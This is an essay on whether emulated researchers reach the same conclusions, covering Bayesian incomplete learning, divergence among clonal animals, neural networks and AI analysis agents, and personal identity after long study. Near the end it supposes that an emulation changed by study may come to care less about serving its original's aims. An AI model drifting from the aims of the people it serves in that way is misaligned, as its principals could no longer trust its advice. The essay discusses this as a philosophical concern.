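The sceptic and the optimist saw the same trials, but when the fourth condition fails, each researcher decides for herself what to try. Suppose everyone knows that a familiar method works half the time, but nobody knows that a new method works 80 per cent of the time. Each of two researchers always uses whichever method looks better to her at the moment, and gives her first guess about the new method the weight of five trials.

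The first researcher expects the new method to work 40 per cent of the time, Beta(2, 3), and the familiar method to work 50 per cent of the time, so she uses the familiar one. It works as often as she expected, which gives her no reason to reconsider. For the rest of her career she keeps her 40 per cent estimate and gets 50 successes per 100 attempts, when the new method would have given her 80.

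The second expects 60 per cent, Beta(3, 2), so she tries the new method. Each success raises her estimate and each failure lowers it. If she chooses the new method when the two methods look equal, she gives it up only if its failures outnumber its successes by two. With a true success rate of 80 per cent, the chance that this ever happens is (0.2/0.8)², or 1 in 16. Otherwise she keeps using it and her estimate approaches 80 per cent.

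The two researchers' first guesses were 20 points apart, much closer than those of the sceptic and the optimist, who came to agree. But this difference has a 15/16 chance of becoming permanent, because it leads the researchers to make different decisions about what to look at. A copy of the second researcher that was slightly too pessimistic about the new method would do what the first researcher does, and nothing in its records would show that it had gone wrong.

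The obvious remedy is to try the method that looks worse, in order to learn about it. Whether this is worthwhile for the first researcher depends on how much she values later successes. She could try the new method once, try it again if it works, and adopt it if it works both times. If each success is worth 90 per cent as much as one a trial earlier, this plan is slightly better than never trying, by her own estimates. If each success is worth only two thirds as much as one a trial earlier, trying the new method is not worthwhile, even if a single trial were guaranteed to reveal its true success rate. A researcher under pressure to produce results soon may therefore be entirely rational in never finding out how well the method works. Even if she follows the two-trial plan, there is a 20 per cent chance that the first trial fails and she returns to the familiar method for good.

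Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, proved a general version of this. He treated a seller choosing among a few prices as a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts, and showed that even a seller who balances experiment against profit perfectly may never learn the full truth about demand. Economists call this incomplete learning. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, note that when the options are independent and later rewards count for less, there is always some chance that the best possible strategy settles on a worse option. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found that whether a learner eventually reaches the best choice depends on details such as how smoothly the payoff varies from one choice to the next.

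A learner who is willing to give up some profit can do much better than this suggests. Harrison and colleagues modified the strategy of always charging the price that looks best so that, however many customers arrive, the seller loses only a limited amount compared with someone who knows the correct demand curve from the start. They also show that a seller who avoids uninformative prices learns the correct curve exponentially fast. The influence of the start can therefore be removed with only a limited loss of profit when someone can list the options and say which would be informative. The statistician could not have done this on her first day, because she did not yet know what algebraic geometry could offer her and so had not considered studying it.

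### When a new idea arrives

Bayes' rule redistributes probability among hypotheses the reasoner already has. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a theory of what happens when new hypotheses are added. They observe that in the standard account, the set of possibilities a person considers can only shrink, as evidence rules some out. Columbus, however, could plan for sinking, turning back, losing some of his ships or reaching India, but not for finding a continent he did not know existed.

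The difficulty begins even before a new hypothesis appears, because people can learn without making new observations. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity predicted a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had no new data. One reply is that he learned that his theory implied the old observation, and updated on that logical fact. But an ideal Bayesian already gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it would have had nothing to learn. The encyclopedia describes attempts to relax this requirement, each with its own problems. The gap is serious for emulating a mathematician, because a perfect Bayesian would know every theorem before starting work. It also matters for the statistician, who learned mostly from textbooks and calculation during the two years.

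The philosopher John Earman made the case harder with the example of a physics student. The first thing she hears about relativity is that it accounts for the orbit of Mercury, and her confidence in Newton's theory falls. She cannot have updated on this fact, because she had never heard of relativity and so had no earlier probability for the fact.

A natural suggestion is to keep the odds between the old theories the same and lower their probabilities to fit in the new one. Suppose the student gives two old theories odds of 1 to 2. When she hears of the new theory, the odds become 1 : 2 : *x*. The probability of the first theory, among those she has considered, falls from 1/3 to 1/(3 + *x*). If *x* is 3, she gives the old theories 1/6 and 1/3 and the new one 1/2.

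Karni and Vierø reach a similar rule by asking how a consistent person would choose between bets as her awareness grew. They define a state of the world by which consequence each possible action would have, so two actions and two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. If she discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9. Suppose the original four had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and she comes to think there is an even chance that one of the five new states is the true one. The original four probabilities then halve to 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. If she later learned that the new states were impossible, ordinary Bayesian updating would restore her original probabilities, which is why the theory is called reverse Bayesianism. If she discovers a new action instead, each old state splits into several, whose probabilities add up to that of the original.

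In a later paper, Karni and Vierø explain that a person's attitude to risk and the relative probabilities of the events she already knew about carry over from her old beliefs when something unforeseen happens, so someone who knows those beliefs can predict part of what she will do.

The value of *x*, however, does not carry over. Suppose two researchers both give the two old theories odds of 1 to 2. When they hear of a new approach, one sets *x* at 3, which gives it a probability of a half, and the other sets *x* at 0.03, which gives it about 1 per cent. If every relevant result favours the new approach by 2 to 1 over both old theories, the second researcher needs seven results before she thinks it more probable than not. That would not take long if the results simply arrived, but if she only spends time on ideas to which she gives at least a 5 per cent chance, she will not look for them.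 She is then in the same position as the researcher who never tried the new method.

The researcher's old beliefs also don't determine which new ideas occur to her, or when. The statistician came across algebraic geometry because she knew a geometer when she was a student. Someone with the same opinions about statistics but different friends might still have been running simulations at the end of the two years.

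Some Bayesians would have a person reserve a little probability from the start for hypotheses she has not thought of. This is sensible modesty, and it could keep her from becoming nearly certain of the less wrong of two bad theories. But it does not help much with the value of *x*. An unspecified hypothesis makes no definite predictions, so she can't use evidence to adjust its probability in the normal way. When a specific idea comes up, she still has to decide how much of the reserve to give it.

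Two emulations of a researcher could give the same probability to every hypothesis she had considered and still respond differently to the first one she had not. The response must therefore depend on other parts of her, such as her taste in explanations, the analogies that come to her, and her trust in the colleague who suggested the idea. If the builders copied those too, her starting state would influence her response to new ideas much more than you would expect from her explicit beliefs alone.

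### Whether the old odds should survive

Even the part that reverse Bayesianism does fix, the old odds, is disputed. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the conservative spirit of Bayesian learning extends to new concepts. Stefánsson told a seminar at Stockholm University that the proposal to keep these odds is "not generally fitting", and that he and Steele defended a more restricted principle instead.

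A new concept could upset the old odds. Suppose a researcher gets a result that looks too good to be true. She thinks the cause is either a bug in her code or a fault in her data, at odds of 1 to 2. Then a colleague tells her about leakage, in which some of the data used to test a model were also used to train it. She had never heard of this. If she counts leakage as a kind of data fault, the odds stay at 1 to 2 and a bug keeps its probability of 1/3. If she counts it as a third possibility with the same weight as a bug, the odds become 1 : 2 : 1. The probability of a bug then falls to 1/4, and the probability of a data fault, including leakage, rises to 3/4. Both calculations follow the rule of keeping the old odds. The results differ because "a fault in the data" has a different meaning in each, and she may never have decided which she meant.

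Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani by dividing the process into two stages. The person must work out how her old possibilities fit into the new list before she can extend her probabilities to it. Reverse Bayesianism concerns the second stage, and on this view it cannot be stated properly without a theory of the first. This seems right to the extent that the choice in the leakage example came before any arithmetic. It also suggests another way two near-identical copies could diverge, since they might agree on every probability but understand their own categories differently.

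A discovery can eliminate possibilities as well as add them. Karni and Vierø give the example of the speed of light. In Newton's mechanics, light from a moving torch should travel faster than light from a stationary one. The finding that both travel at the same speed added a state that physicists had thought impossible and ruled out what they had taken for granted. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalized the theory so that discovering a new consequence can reduce the probability of some old states to zero. This makes the model more realistic, but the old beliefs then predict less.

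### Which questions depend on who starts

These arguments imply that the starting person matters much more in some kinds of research than in others. The person matters least where anyone can check an answer once it is found, and mathematical proof is the clearest case. The optimist and the sceptic can agree that a proof is correct without a run of trials, because a computer can check it line by line. Where a person starts still affects whether she finds the proof, how long she takes and which theorem she thinks is worth proving. But if an emulation of the statistician produced her counterexample, the laboratory could accept it without knowing how good the copy was.

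Questions with plentiful, shared and repeatable evidence come next. One example is how often a method succeeds, as long as somebody tries it. People with different starting beliefs may disagree for a hundred trials or more, but further trials will bring them to agreement. A laboratory can also assign the trials, so that one researcher's pessimism doesn't keep her from ever collecting the evidence.

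Where a person starts matters much more when the question is which framework to use. A framework helps to determine what counts as a possibility, which experiments look promising and how much of a chance to give a new idea. Much of the relevant evidence is already known, so new data may not arrive to bring people together. Objective Bayesian philosophers hope to reduce the influence of the starting point by requiring everyone to begin from neutral probabilities, but which probabilities are neutral depends on how a person describes the problem. The encyclopedia gives the example of a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the possible lengths gives a 1/3 chance that the side is less than 2 centimetres. Someone who spreads it evenly over the possible areas, from 1 to 16 square centimetres, gives a 1/5 chance. Objective Bayesians have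 ways of choosing between such descriptions, and one of them gives a chance of 1/2. But researchers who disagree about frameworks usually also disagree about how to describe the problem.

Starting beliefs may matter most in judgements of risk, because the decisive evidence is the event that everyone wants to avoid. Suppose one researcher thinks that a procedure will cause a disaster once in 1,000 uses, with a Beta(1, 999) prior, and another thinks once in 100,000, with a Beta(1, 99,999) prior. After 100 uses without a disaster, their estimates are 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 100,100. They began a factor of 100 apart and are still a factor of 91 apart, although they have seen the same evidence and reasoned perfectly. Nobody would run the procedure 100,000 times to settle the matter, and the first researcher, if she is in charge, may not allow even the first 100. In QuantEcon's simulations, the pairs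 of people who took longest to agree were also watching for a rare event, in their case a coin that almost never landed heads.

The statistician's advice to restate the question also depended on who she was, because it rested on her view of what the laboratory really needed to know. A laboratory that wants such advice from an emulation has to care which person it copies and how well. It also has to consider how her aims might change, since two years of study may alter what she wants, and Bayesian updating accounts only for changes in what she believes.

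## How far apart do identical starting points end up?

If a researcher's starting state determined her conclusions, repeated runs from that state would all reach the same ones. Nobody can test this on a person, but biologists can raise animals with the same genes in the same conditions, and engineers can start the same AI system on the same task repeatedly. In most of these experiments, the runs diverge early, but how far apart they end up varies a great deal by kind of task.

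### Mice and fish with the same genes

Freund and colleagues kept 40 female mice of one inbred strain together for three months in a large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. They published the experiment in *Science* in 2013, and Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints the paper with notes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. From these records the researchers calculated each mouse's roaming entropy, which is low for a mouse that keeps to a few places and high for one that spreads its time evenly over the enclosure. They averaged this over each of four 24-day periods and kept a running total.

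The variance between the mice's totals rose 22-fold, from 0.001 after the first period to 0.022 after the fourth. Most of that increase would have occurred even if every mouse had kept its first-period habits, because each total would have grown fourfold and the variance 16-fold. More tellingly, a mouse's roaming in the first period did not reliably predict how fast its total rose afterwards, which suggests that most of the lasting differences emerged in the enclosure. Mice that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons.

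Each mouse's surroundings included 39 others that were also changing. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, avoided this problem with the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose daughters are clones of their mothers. They isolated 31 fish at birth in matching compartments, and let another 63 live with siblings for 7 or 28 days before isolating them too. At seven weeks, they put each fish alone in a round arena on four separate days and measured how far it swam in five minutes. From these distances they calculated repeatability:

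*R* = *V*(between fish) / (*V*(between fish) + *V*(within fish))

The first variance measures how much the fish differ in their typical distances, and the second how much one fish varies from test to test. *R* is 0 if the fish are interchangeable and 1 if each always swims its own fixed distance. *R* was about 0.3, and early company made no detectable difference. The fish also varied about as much as genetically diverse fish of a related species that the team had tested similarly.

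According to *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, clonal fish separated at birth already differ in activity on their first day. *Born This Way* reports tracking 107 clonal fish second by second for 12 hours a day over their first 28 days, and concludes that individuality begins before birth. *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* supports the same conclusion but leaves room for further change throughout life.

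Nobody has established why the animals diverge. Freund and colleagues suggest a few remaining genetic differences, chance in how genes switch on, or chemical changes around the DNA that build up with experience. Bierbach and colleagues add that tiny differences in temperature, smell or food might start a feedback loop that makes each fish develop differently.

Two animals with the same genes start out much less alike than two copies of an adult mind would. Genes guide how a body builds a brain, but they don't contain a statistician's twenty years of experience. These experiments therefore cannot show how far two copies of an adult would separate, but they do show that animals with the same genes become reliably different even in a laboratory, where researchers control food, light and company.

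### Networks that start from the same weights

An engineer can copy a neural network's starting state exactly. Training normally begins from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so two networks can differ in either or both.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how much a tiny change to a network's weights affects where training ends up. They trained a network for a while, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Then they blended the two sets of weights in various proportions. If the blends made many more errors than either network, the two had reached different solutions. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led to different solutions, but this sensitivity faded quickly with further training. Networks that had already been through pre-training, the long general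 training that precedes training on a particular task, were orders of magnitude more stable, though extra pre-training made some language models less stable.

Data order also matters. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) summarises earlier experiments by Frankle and colleagues. Two copies of a network trained on the same data in different orders usually reached different solutions, but copies that started from the same pre-trained weights reached the same one. An emulation of an experienced adult is probably more like a pre-trained network than like a newborn fish, so there is some reason to expect its runs to stay closer together.

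Different solutions can still perform equally well. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein compared fifty training runs of language models in five sizes and found them highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final error was 0.0072 when models shared their starting weights and differed only in data order, 0.0076 when they differed only in starting weights, and 0.0082 when they differed in both. Changing the data order alone therefore produced nearly as much spread as changing both.

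The runs differ much more on unfamiliar problems. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, took BERT, a pre-trained language model, and trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. On a simple new kind of case, such as recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, their scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

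But some starting points do determine the result. For *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), researchers pre-trained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and data order, then trained each on a new task. They repeated this second stage fourteen times for seven of the models, with a different data order each time. Good and bad models gave consistent results, and only borderline models varied widely. BERT may have been borderline on McCoy and colleagues' test. The models' errors at the end of pre-training did not show which were good, so a test of the starting state could have missed what determined how each would learn.

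### One AI researcher, many attempts

AI agents that do research usually learn through their context and the files they write, not through their weights. They are a closer model of how an emulated researcher would work, although they don't emulate any particular person.

In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave sixteen sessions of one model the same database of 12,499 porous crystals and a week to find the best one for storing methane. All sixteen began by submitting a simulation, but no two took the same first five actions. Some trained a model to predict which crystals were worth simulating, some ran quick rough simulations of as many as possible, some worked through candidates one at a time, and some designed new structures. The number of crystals they reported screening ranged from 106 to 5,006. Their results were still similar.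 Kim ran calculations on about 2,300 of the structures, and agents had reported all of the nine best among them.

Fifteen of the sixteen agents also chose the same faulty database entry as the best material. Someone had removed the charged particles that belong between the material's layers, and the simulation treated the gap as storage space. At least ten agents noticed something odd about the entry, but each took the oddity as the reason for the material's excellent performance. Eight of the sixteen had to pass extra checks, which made them far more likely to reproduce their own results, but seven of those eight still chose the faulty entry. Agreement among runs that share a model and a database is weak evidence that the answer is right.

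On other tasks, the runs stay apart. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight runs of one agent on the same open-ended programming problem. The runs' best scores levelled off at values from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained after much more computation. Each run kept refining the sort of solution it had found early on, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. Periodically clearing the agent's conversation history while keeping its files was enough to raise the average score over eleven tasks from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the agents were held in place partly by what they had accumulated during the run, since they all started from the same state.

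How far apart identical runs end up seems to depend on the kind of progress the task needs. In *AutoScientists* (2026), three runs tried different ways to improve the training of a small language model and finished with almost equal errors of 0.9777, 0.9795 and 0.9780. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), gains from good engineering reappeared in every run, while gains that depended on an insight varied more. Runs that start identically can also pick up different inputs along the way. For *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), researchers generated 30 research plans from the same document. The plans overlapped substantially but varied, possibly in part because the agent's searches turned up different papers each time.

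### Analysts who share a dataset

The human comparison comes from *Many analysts, one data set* (2018), in which Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2.93 means nearly three times the odds for players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Silberzahn and colleagues found that none of the analysts' prior beliefs, expertise or peer-rated quality of work readily explained the differences.

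Each team analysed the data only once, so the study cannot show how much of the spread comes from lasting differences between the teams and how much from choices that the same team might have made differently on another day.

AI analysts can repeat the exercise, and much of the spread appears even when the analyst stays the same. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave language models a routine analysis of government appointments, running each of 48 configurations ten times. Runs of the same configuration produced slopes of different signs and sizes, mostly because of small decisions about sorting and missing values. This happened even with the setting that makes a model favour its most probable next word, although the relationship was not significant in most runs. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) made nearly 5,000 runs on three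 datasets, including the one on referees, and found that independent runs often led to opposite conclusions.

A single choice can account for most of the disagreement. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six claims about ten years of trading in one American investment fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1 per cent a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell 4.6 per cent. That choice explained 95 per cent of the variance in the estimates. Some choices depended strongly on the starting model. To test market efficiency, 87 per cent of agents running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, while every agent running Opus 4.6 chose another.

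Conclusions may vary less than methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran the coding agents Claude Code and Codex twenty times each on survey data that 73 human teams had already analysed, to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Both agents used a wide variety of methods, but Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in only 2 runs and Codex in 3, compared with 8 of 72 human teams.

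Small differences in starting state can grow as the work proceeds. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told some agents to hold one view of a disputed question and others to hold the opposite view, with 20 runs for each. Each agent fitted ten statistical models a round for ten rounds, seeing its earlier results as it went, and then picked one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged over the next nine. On the immigration question, the final gap was 72 per cent of the gap between human teams with opposed views. An examiner who compared only the first round would have concluded that the assigned beliefs made no difference.

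Alizadeh and colleagues' study seems to contradict this, because telling agents to oppose immigration hardly moved the estimates, but the two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents given a belief with agents given none, and averaged over every model an agent fitted. Miao and colleagues compared agents given opposed beliefs and counted only the result each agent chose to report, and that choice widened the gap. An assigned belief is also a much smaller difference in starting point than the difference between two researchers' careers.

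### Spread within one person and between people

Silberzahn and colleagues could not run each team several times, but a laboratory could run each person's emulation several times and compare the spread among those runs with the distance between different people's emulations. The calculation is the same as for the fish, with people in place of fish and runs in place of swimming tests.

Suppose a laboratory emulates a statistician, a physicist and an economist, and runs each emulation four times on two problems. At the end of each run, it records the emulation's estimate, in per cent, of the chance that a proposed method will work. The numbers are invented.

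| Emulated person | Problem A: four runs | Average | Problem B: four runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 33, 21, 39, 27 | 30 | 61, 37, 19, 43 | 40 |
| Physicist | 49, 57, 43, 51 | 50 | 45, 35, 65, 55 | 50 |
| Economist | 81, 67, 59, 73 | 70 | 55, 85, 35, 65 | 60 |

On problem A, the variance among one person's runs averages 60, and the variance of the three people's averages is 400. Some of that 400 is luck, because even interchangeable people would have slightly different averages after four runs. The luck amounts to about 60/4 = 15, which leaves 385 for real differences between the people. The share of the variation that comes from the person is

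385 / (385 + 60) ≈ 0.87

On problem B, the variance within a person is 300, and the variance of the averages is 100. Subtracting 300/4 = 75 leaves 25, so the share is

25 / (25 + 300) ≈ 0.08

On problem A, the starting point explains most of the outcome. Rerunning the statistician's emulation typically moves the answer by about 8 points, but replacing her with the economist moves it by 40. The laboratory should think hard about whom it copies, and one run will give a fair idea of what that person would conclude. On problem B, one run reveals little about the person. The statistician's most optimistic run is more optimistic than two of the economist's. The laboratory would do better to run the emulation many times and look at the full range of answers.

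A person can have a real influence even when the share is low. With 100 runs each, the luck in the averages on problem B would fall from 75 to 3, and a consistent difference of ten points between two people would show clearly. The share also depends on which people the laboratory compares. Three statisticians from one department would produce a lower share than this trio, even if each emulation behaved as before. Three people are too few for a reliable estimate of how much people differ, however many times the laboratory runs them.

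*Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, provides a similar comparison for AI agents. For DeepSeek and Gemini, the variation between repeated attempts was 63 per cent as large as the variation between the nine agents tested. For GPT and Claude, which repeated fewer problems, the variation between attempts was larger than the variation between agents. An agent that solved a problem the first time solved it again in 70 per cent of further attempts, while one that failed the first time succeeded in only 6 per cent. Success was therefore far from random, even though it was a poor guide to which agent had made the attempt.

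Comparing methods can give a different picture from comparing scores. Alizadeh and colleagues measured how many choices any two statistical models had in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.70 for two models fitted by Codex, about 0.45 for two fitted by Claude Code and 0.55 for one from each. Codex's analyses had a recognisable style, but Claude Code's resembled Codex's more than they resembled each other. This may be partly because Claude Code fitted about three times as many models per run, many of them deliberate variations.

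A laboratory would therefore have to decide which outcome matters before calculating a share. For the statistician, the outcome could be her final estimate, the methods she tried or the question she came to think was worth asking. In two runs she might reach the same estimate but different views about what the laboratory should aim for.

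## When does learning turn the emulation into someone else?

An emulation that comes to want something new from its work raises two worries. The first is that it has changed in a way the original researcher never would have, because its learning rule was slightly wrong or because it worked in a sealed computer with no geometer to write to. The second is that it has changed exactly as she would have, and has become someone whose judgement she never agreed to trust.

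Better copying would prevent changes that the original researcher would not have gone through herself, but not the changes that she would have. On her first day, the statistician lets the laboratory act on her emulation's conclusions because she trusts her own judgement. After two years of study, the emulation advises restating the question, which the statistician would have called an evasion on that first day. Employers routinely accept such changes in the researchers they hire, but when a person changes, her earlier self is no longer around to object. An emulation running at five times human speed completes two years of study in 146 days, so the original is less than five months older and may reject the advice given in her name.

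### How much of her is left after two years

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's survival over time is a matter of degree. Parfit (1973) called a psychological relation direct when it holds between an experience and the later memory of it, between an intention and the action that carries it out, or between different expressions of one lasting character trait. Connectedness consists of these direct relations, and continuity consists of a chain of them. If the statistician has forgotten a certain day in her first month, she has no direct memory connection to it, but she still has continuity of memory with it if, on every day since, she could remember the day before.

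Suppose each month of study preserves 97 per cent of the connections between the statistician and the person she was on her first day, and the losses fall at random. After two years, about 48 per cent (0.97²⁴) would remain. If an emulation of her worked for ten years, less than 3 per cent (0.97¹²⁰) would remain. Continuity would still be unbroken, because each month has so much in common with the month before. Gradual learning can therefore turn the emulation into someone else if connectedness matters, but not if continuity is all that matters. The change need not happen on any particular day.

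The figures are invented, and counting connections gives a forgotten train journey the same weight as a lost commitment to honesty. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, offers a better picture, describing a person's beliefs and desires as a web. The convictions, values and projects around which she has built the rest are at the centre, and passing perceptions and whims are at the edge. Much can change at the edge while the self at the centre stays the same. By contrast, he imagines being turned into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. He would have the same body, but he could not identify with either man, and the neo-Nazi would disgust him.

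By this measure, the statistician has mostly remained the same person. Most of what she learned about polynomials lies at the edge of the web. Her distrust of abstract mathematics was nearer the centre, and she lost it. But her conviction that nobody should claim more than the data support was probably at the centre, and she kept it. It led her to tell the laboratory that its question had no single answer. Noggle admits that there is no sharp boundary between the centre and the edge, so a laboratory could not use his theory to work out how much change is too much.

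### Agreeing to become someone she cannot yet imagine

The statistician might try to settle the matter beforehand by agreeing to become whoever two years of study would make her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that anyone can make such a choice in the usual way. She describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise, such as the taste of an unfamiliar fruit, and experiences that change what people care about. Becoming a parent can do both.

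In ordinary decision theory, a chooser puts a value on each possible outcome, weights it by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. A person facing a transformative experience cannot do this from her own point of view, because she does not know what the outcome will be like for her, and the experience may replace the preferences she would use to value it. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all say that it is wonderful and that no human could understand why. Their reports are sincere, but the change has altered their tastes.

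Studying geometry for two years is a milder case of the same thing. On her first day, the statistician cannot tell what it would be like to find an abstract argument satisfying, and once she finds one satisfying, she will want different things from her work. Paul suggests choosing instead by whether one wants to discover who one will become. The statistician can decide that on her first day, but she would be consenting to a process and could still dislike the result.

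She could instead ask how other statisticians fared after learning geometry, and go by the averages. Paul replies that people want to make such choices from their own perspective, and that relying on averages means giving that up. This matters a good deal to the statistician, whose life and name are at stake, but much less to the laboratory, which only needs to know whether people give better advice after such study.

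### Whether the change is her own

Even if she consents, the change might still be done to her rather than by her. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) presents this difficulty as a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. Suppose a person acquires a new value. If it follows from values she already had, she has only worked out the implications of who she was, and there is no new self. If it does not follow from them, acquiring it was not her doing. Either way, she has not changed herself.

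The statistician's new respect for abstraction illustrates the dilemma. It may have followed from her old wish for results that hold up, in which case the textbook showed her what she was already committed to. If it didn't, the textbook changed her commitments.

Callard argues that the researcher can't make the new value her own by reflecting on it and approving it, because she has only her existing values to approve it with. If she asks whether something is valuable while she already values it, her judgment is biased in its favor. If she asks what a person without that value would think, she learns only about an imaginary person. She might notice that her values would fit together better if she also valued abstraction, but then she has only concluded that she *ought* to value it, and people often fail to value what they think they ought to.

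Deliberate self-improvement does not escape the dilemma. Someone who values her health may join a gym hoping she will come to enjoy exercise. She changes herself, but the new enjoyment serves a value she had from the start, so her case falls on the first side.

Callard's own answer is aspiration. An aspirant tries to see the world as someone who already has the value would see it, and she keeps trying to get it right without knowing exactly what that involves. The person she is trying to become sets the standard by which her efforts succeed or fail. Her present desires cause what she does, but whether those desires are on the right track depends on a self who does not exist yet. Her reasons therefore have one side that she can appreciate now, such as the laboratory's need for an answer, and another that she will fully see only later.

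Aspiration can help a builder tell learning from drift. During her year of correspondence, the statistician struggled to see what the geometer saw, and the same struggle in an emulation would be evidence that the change was the emulation's own. Callard allows that teachers, parents and lovers help bring about such changes, as long as they assist the person's own efforts rather than replace them.

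But a change can be a person's own and still be bad, since a recruit to a sect may strive just as hard to see the world as its elders do. Aspiration also does little to reassure the original. She worried that her later self would overrule her, and if the standard for judging the change belongs to that later self, she is poorly placed to object on the first day.

### Whether a better-informed self can speak for her

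The obvious reason to defer to the later self is that she knows more. Some philosophers build on this idea, holding that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the ways her life could go. Connie Rosati published an influential critique of such theories in 1995, and Norlin (1995) summarised it in a review.

Rosati's main argument starts from the principle that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A fully informed version of her, acting as her adviser, would need emotional capacities she may lack in order to understand all her options. Suppose she freely points out her friends' faults. The adviser can grasp their discomfort only by feeling for them, but if she has no such empathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants. She would then have no more reason to follow the adviser's wishes than a person who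 hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Only a particular sort of person can fully appreciate a life of sympathy or a life of obtuseness, so choosing between them is unlike choosing between flavours of ice cream. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no settled personality with which to prefer one. Norlin thinks this shows that the idea is troublesome, but not that it is impossible.

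After two years of study, an emulation is a limited but working version of the better-informed self, so Rosati's main argument applies to it. The emulation advises restating the question because it has come to care about distinctions that the statistician found tedious, and she may ask why its concerns should count as hers.

Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments work only against theories in which the adviser knows everything. Rosati might accept a theory in which the adviser knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing. This considerably strengthens the case for the emulation, because a course in algebraic geometry falls far short of omniscience and the statistician could have taken it herself. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends even the stronger theories, on the ground that becoming fully informed changes a person in beneficial ways,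 so her judgement keeps its authority. But this defence has to specify whose values make the changes beneficial. If they are the later self's values, the defence assumes what Rosati denies.

A more promising reply is to ask the better-informed self what the actual person should do, since good advice takes account of the person who has to act on it. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, describes a squash player who is so angry after a humiliating defeat that she would hit her opponent with the racquet if she went near her. A fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands, but she would advise the actual player to leave the court and calm down.

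Tubert adds a rule about which of the person's desires the adviser must respect. Some desires depend on others, as when someone wants to catch the number 5 bus because they want to reach the beach. The adviser should correct these, because the bus may not go there. Desires that do not depend on anything else, such as wanting to be at the beach, are part of the situation, and the adviser should leave them alone.

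An emulation that has come to love geometry may want to spend ten years on it. But if it is asked what the laboratory should do, given what the original statistician wanted, it should set that love aside. Its advice would then connect with her concerns, as Rosati requires. This works only if the emulation is willing to advise on those terms, and if study has changed what it cares about, it may also have changed how much it cares about serving her old aims.

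### Spread, muddle and distance

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) faced a larger version of this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". He defined three quantities to describe how such a projection could become unreliable, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

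Spread is how unpredictable the projected person is. If a laboratory runs the statistician's emulation eight times, and five runs advise restating the question, two give a number and one gives up, the spread is large.

Muddle is self-contradiction, as in Yudkowsky's example of someone who would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't. The emulation would be muddled if it demanded more data whenever the laboratory planned to adopt the model and called the delay pointless whenever the laboratory planned to wait.

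Distance is how hard it would be to explain the projected person's wishes to the present one, and how firm the steps between them are. At short distance, the present person would readily agree on hearing the explanation. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. The statistician would give up her large simulations as soon as she saw the curve on which the error stops shrinking, so that change is at short distance. The restated question is at medium distance.

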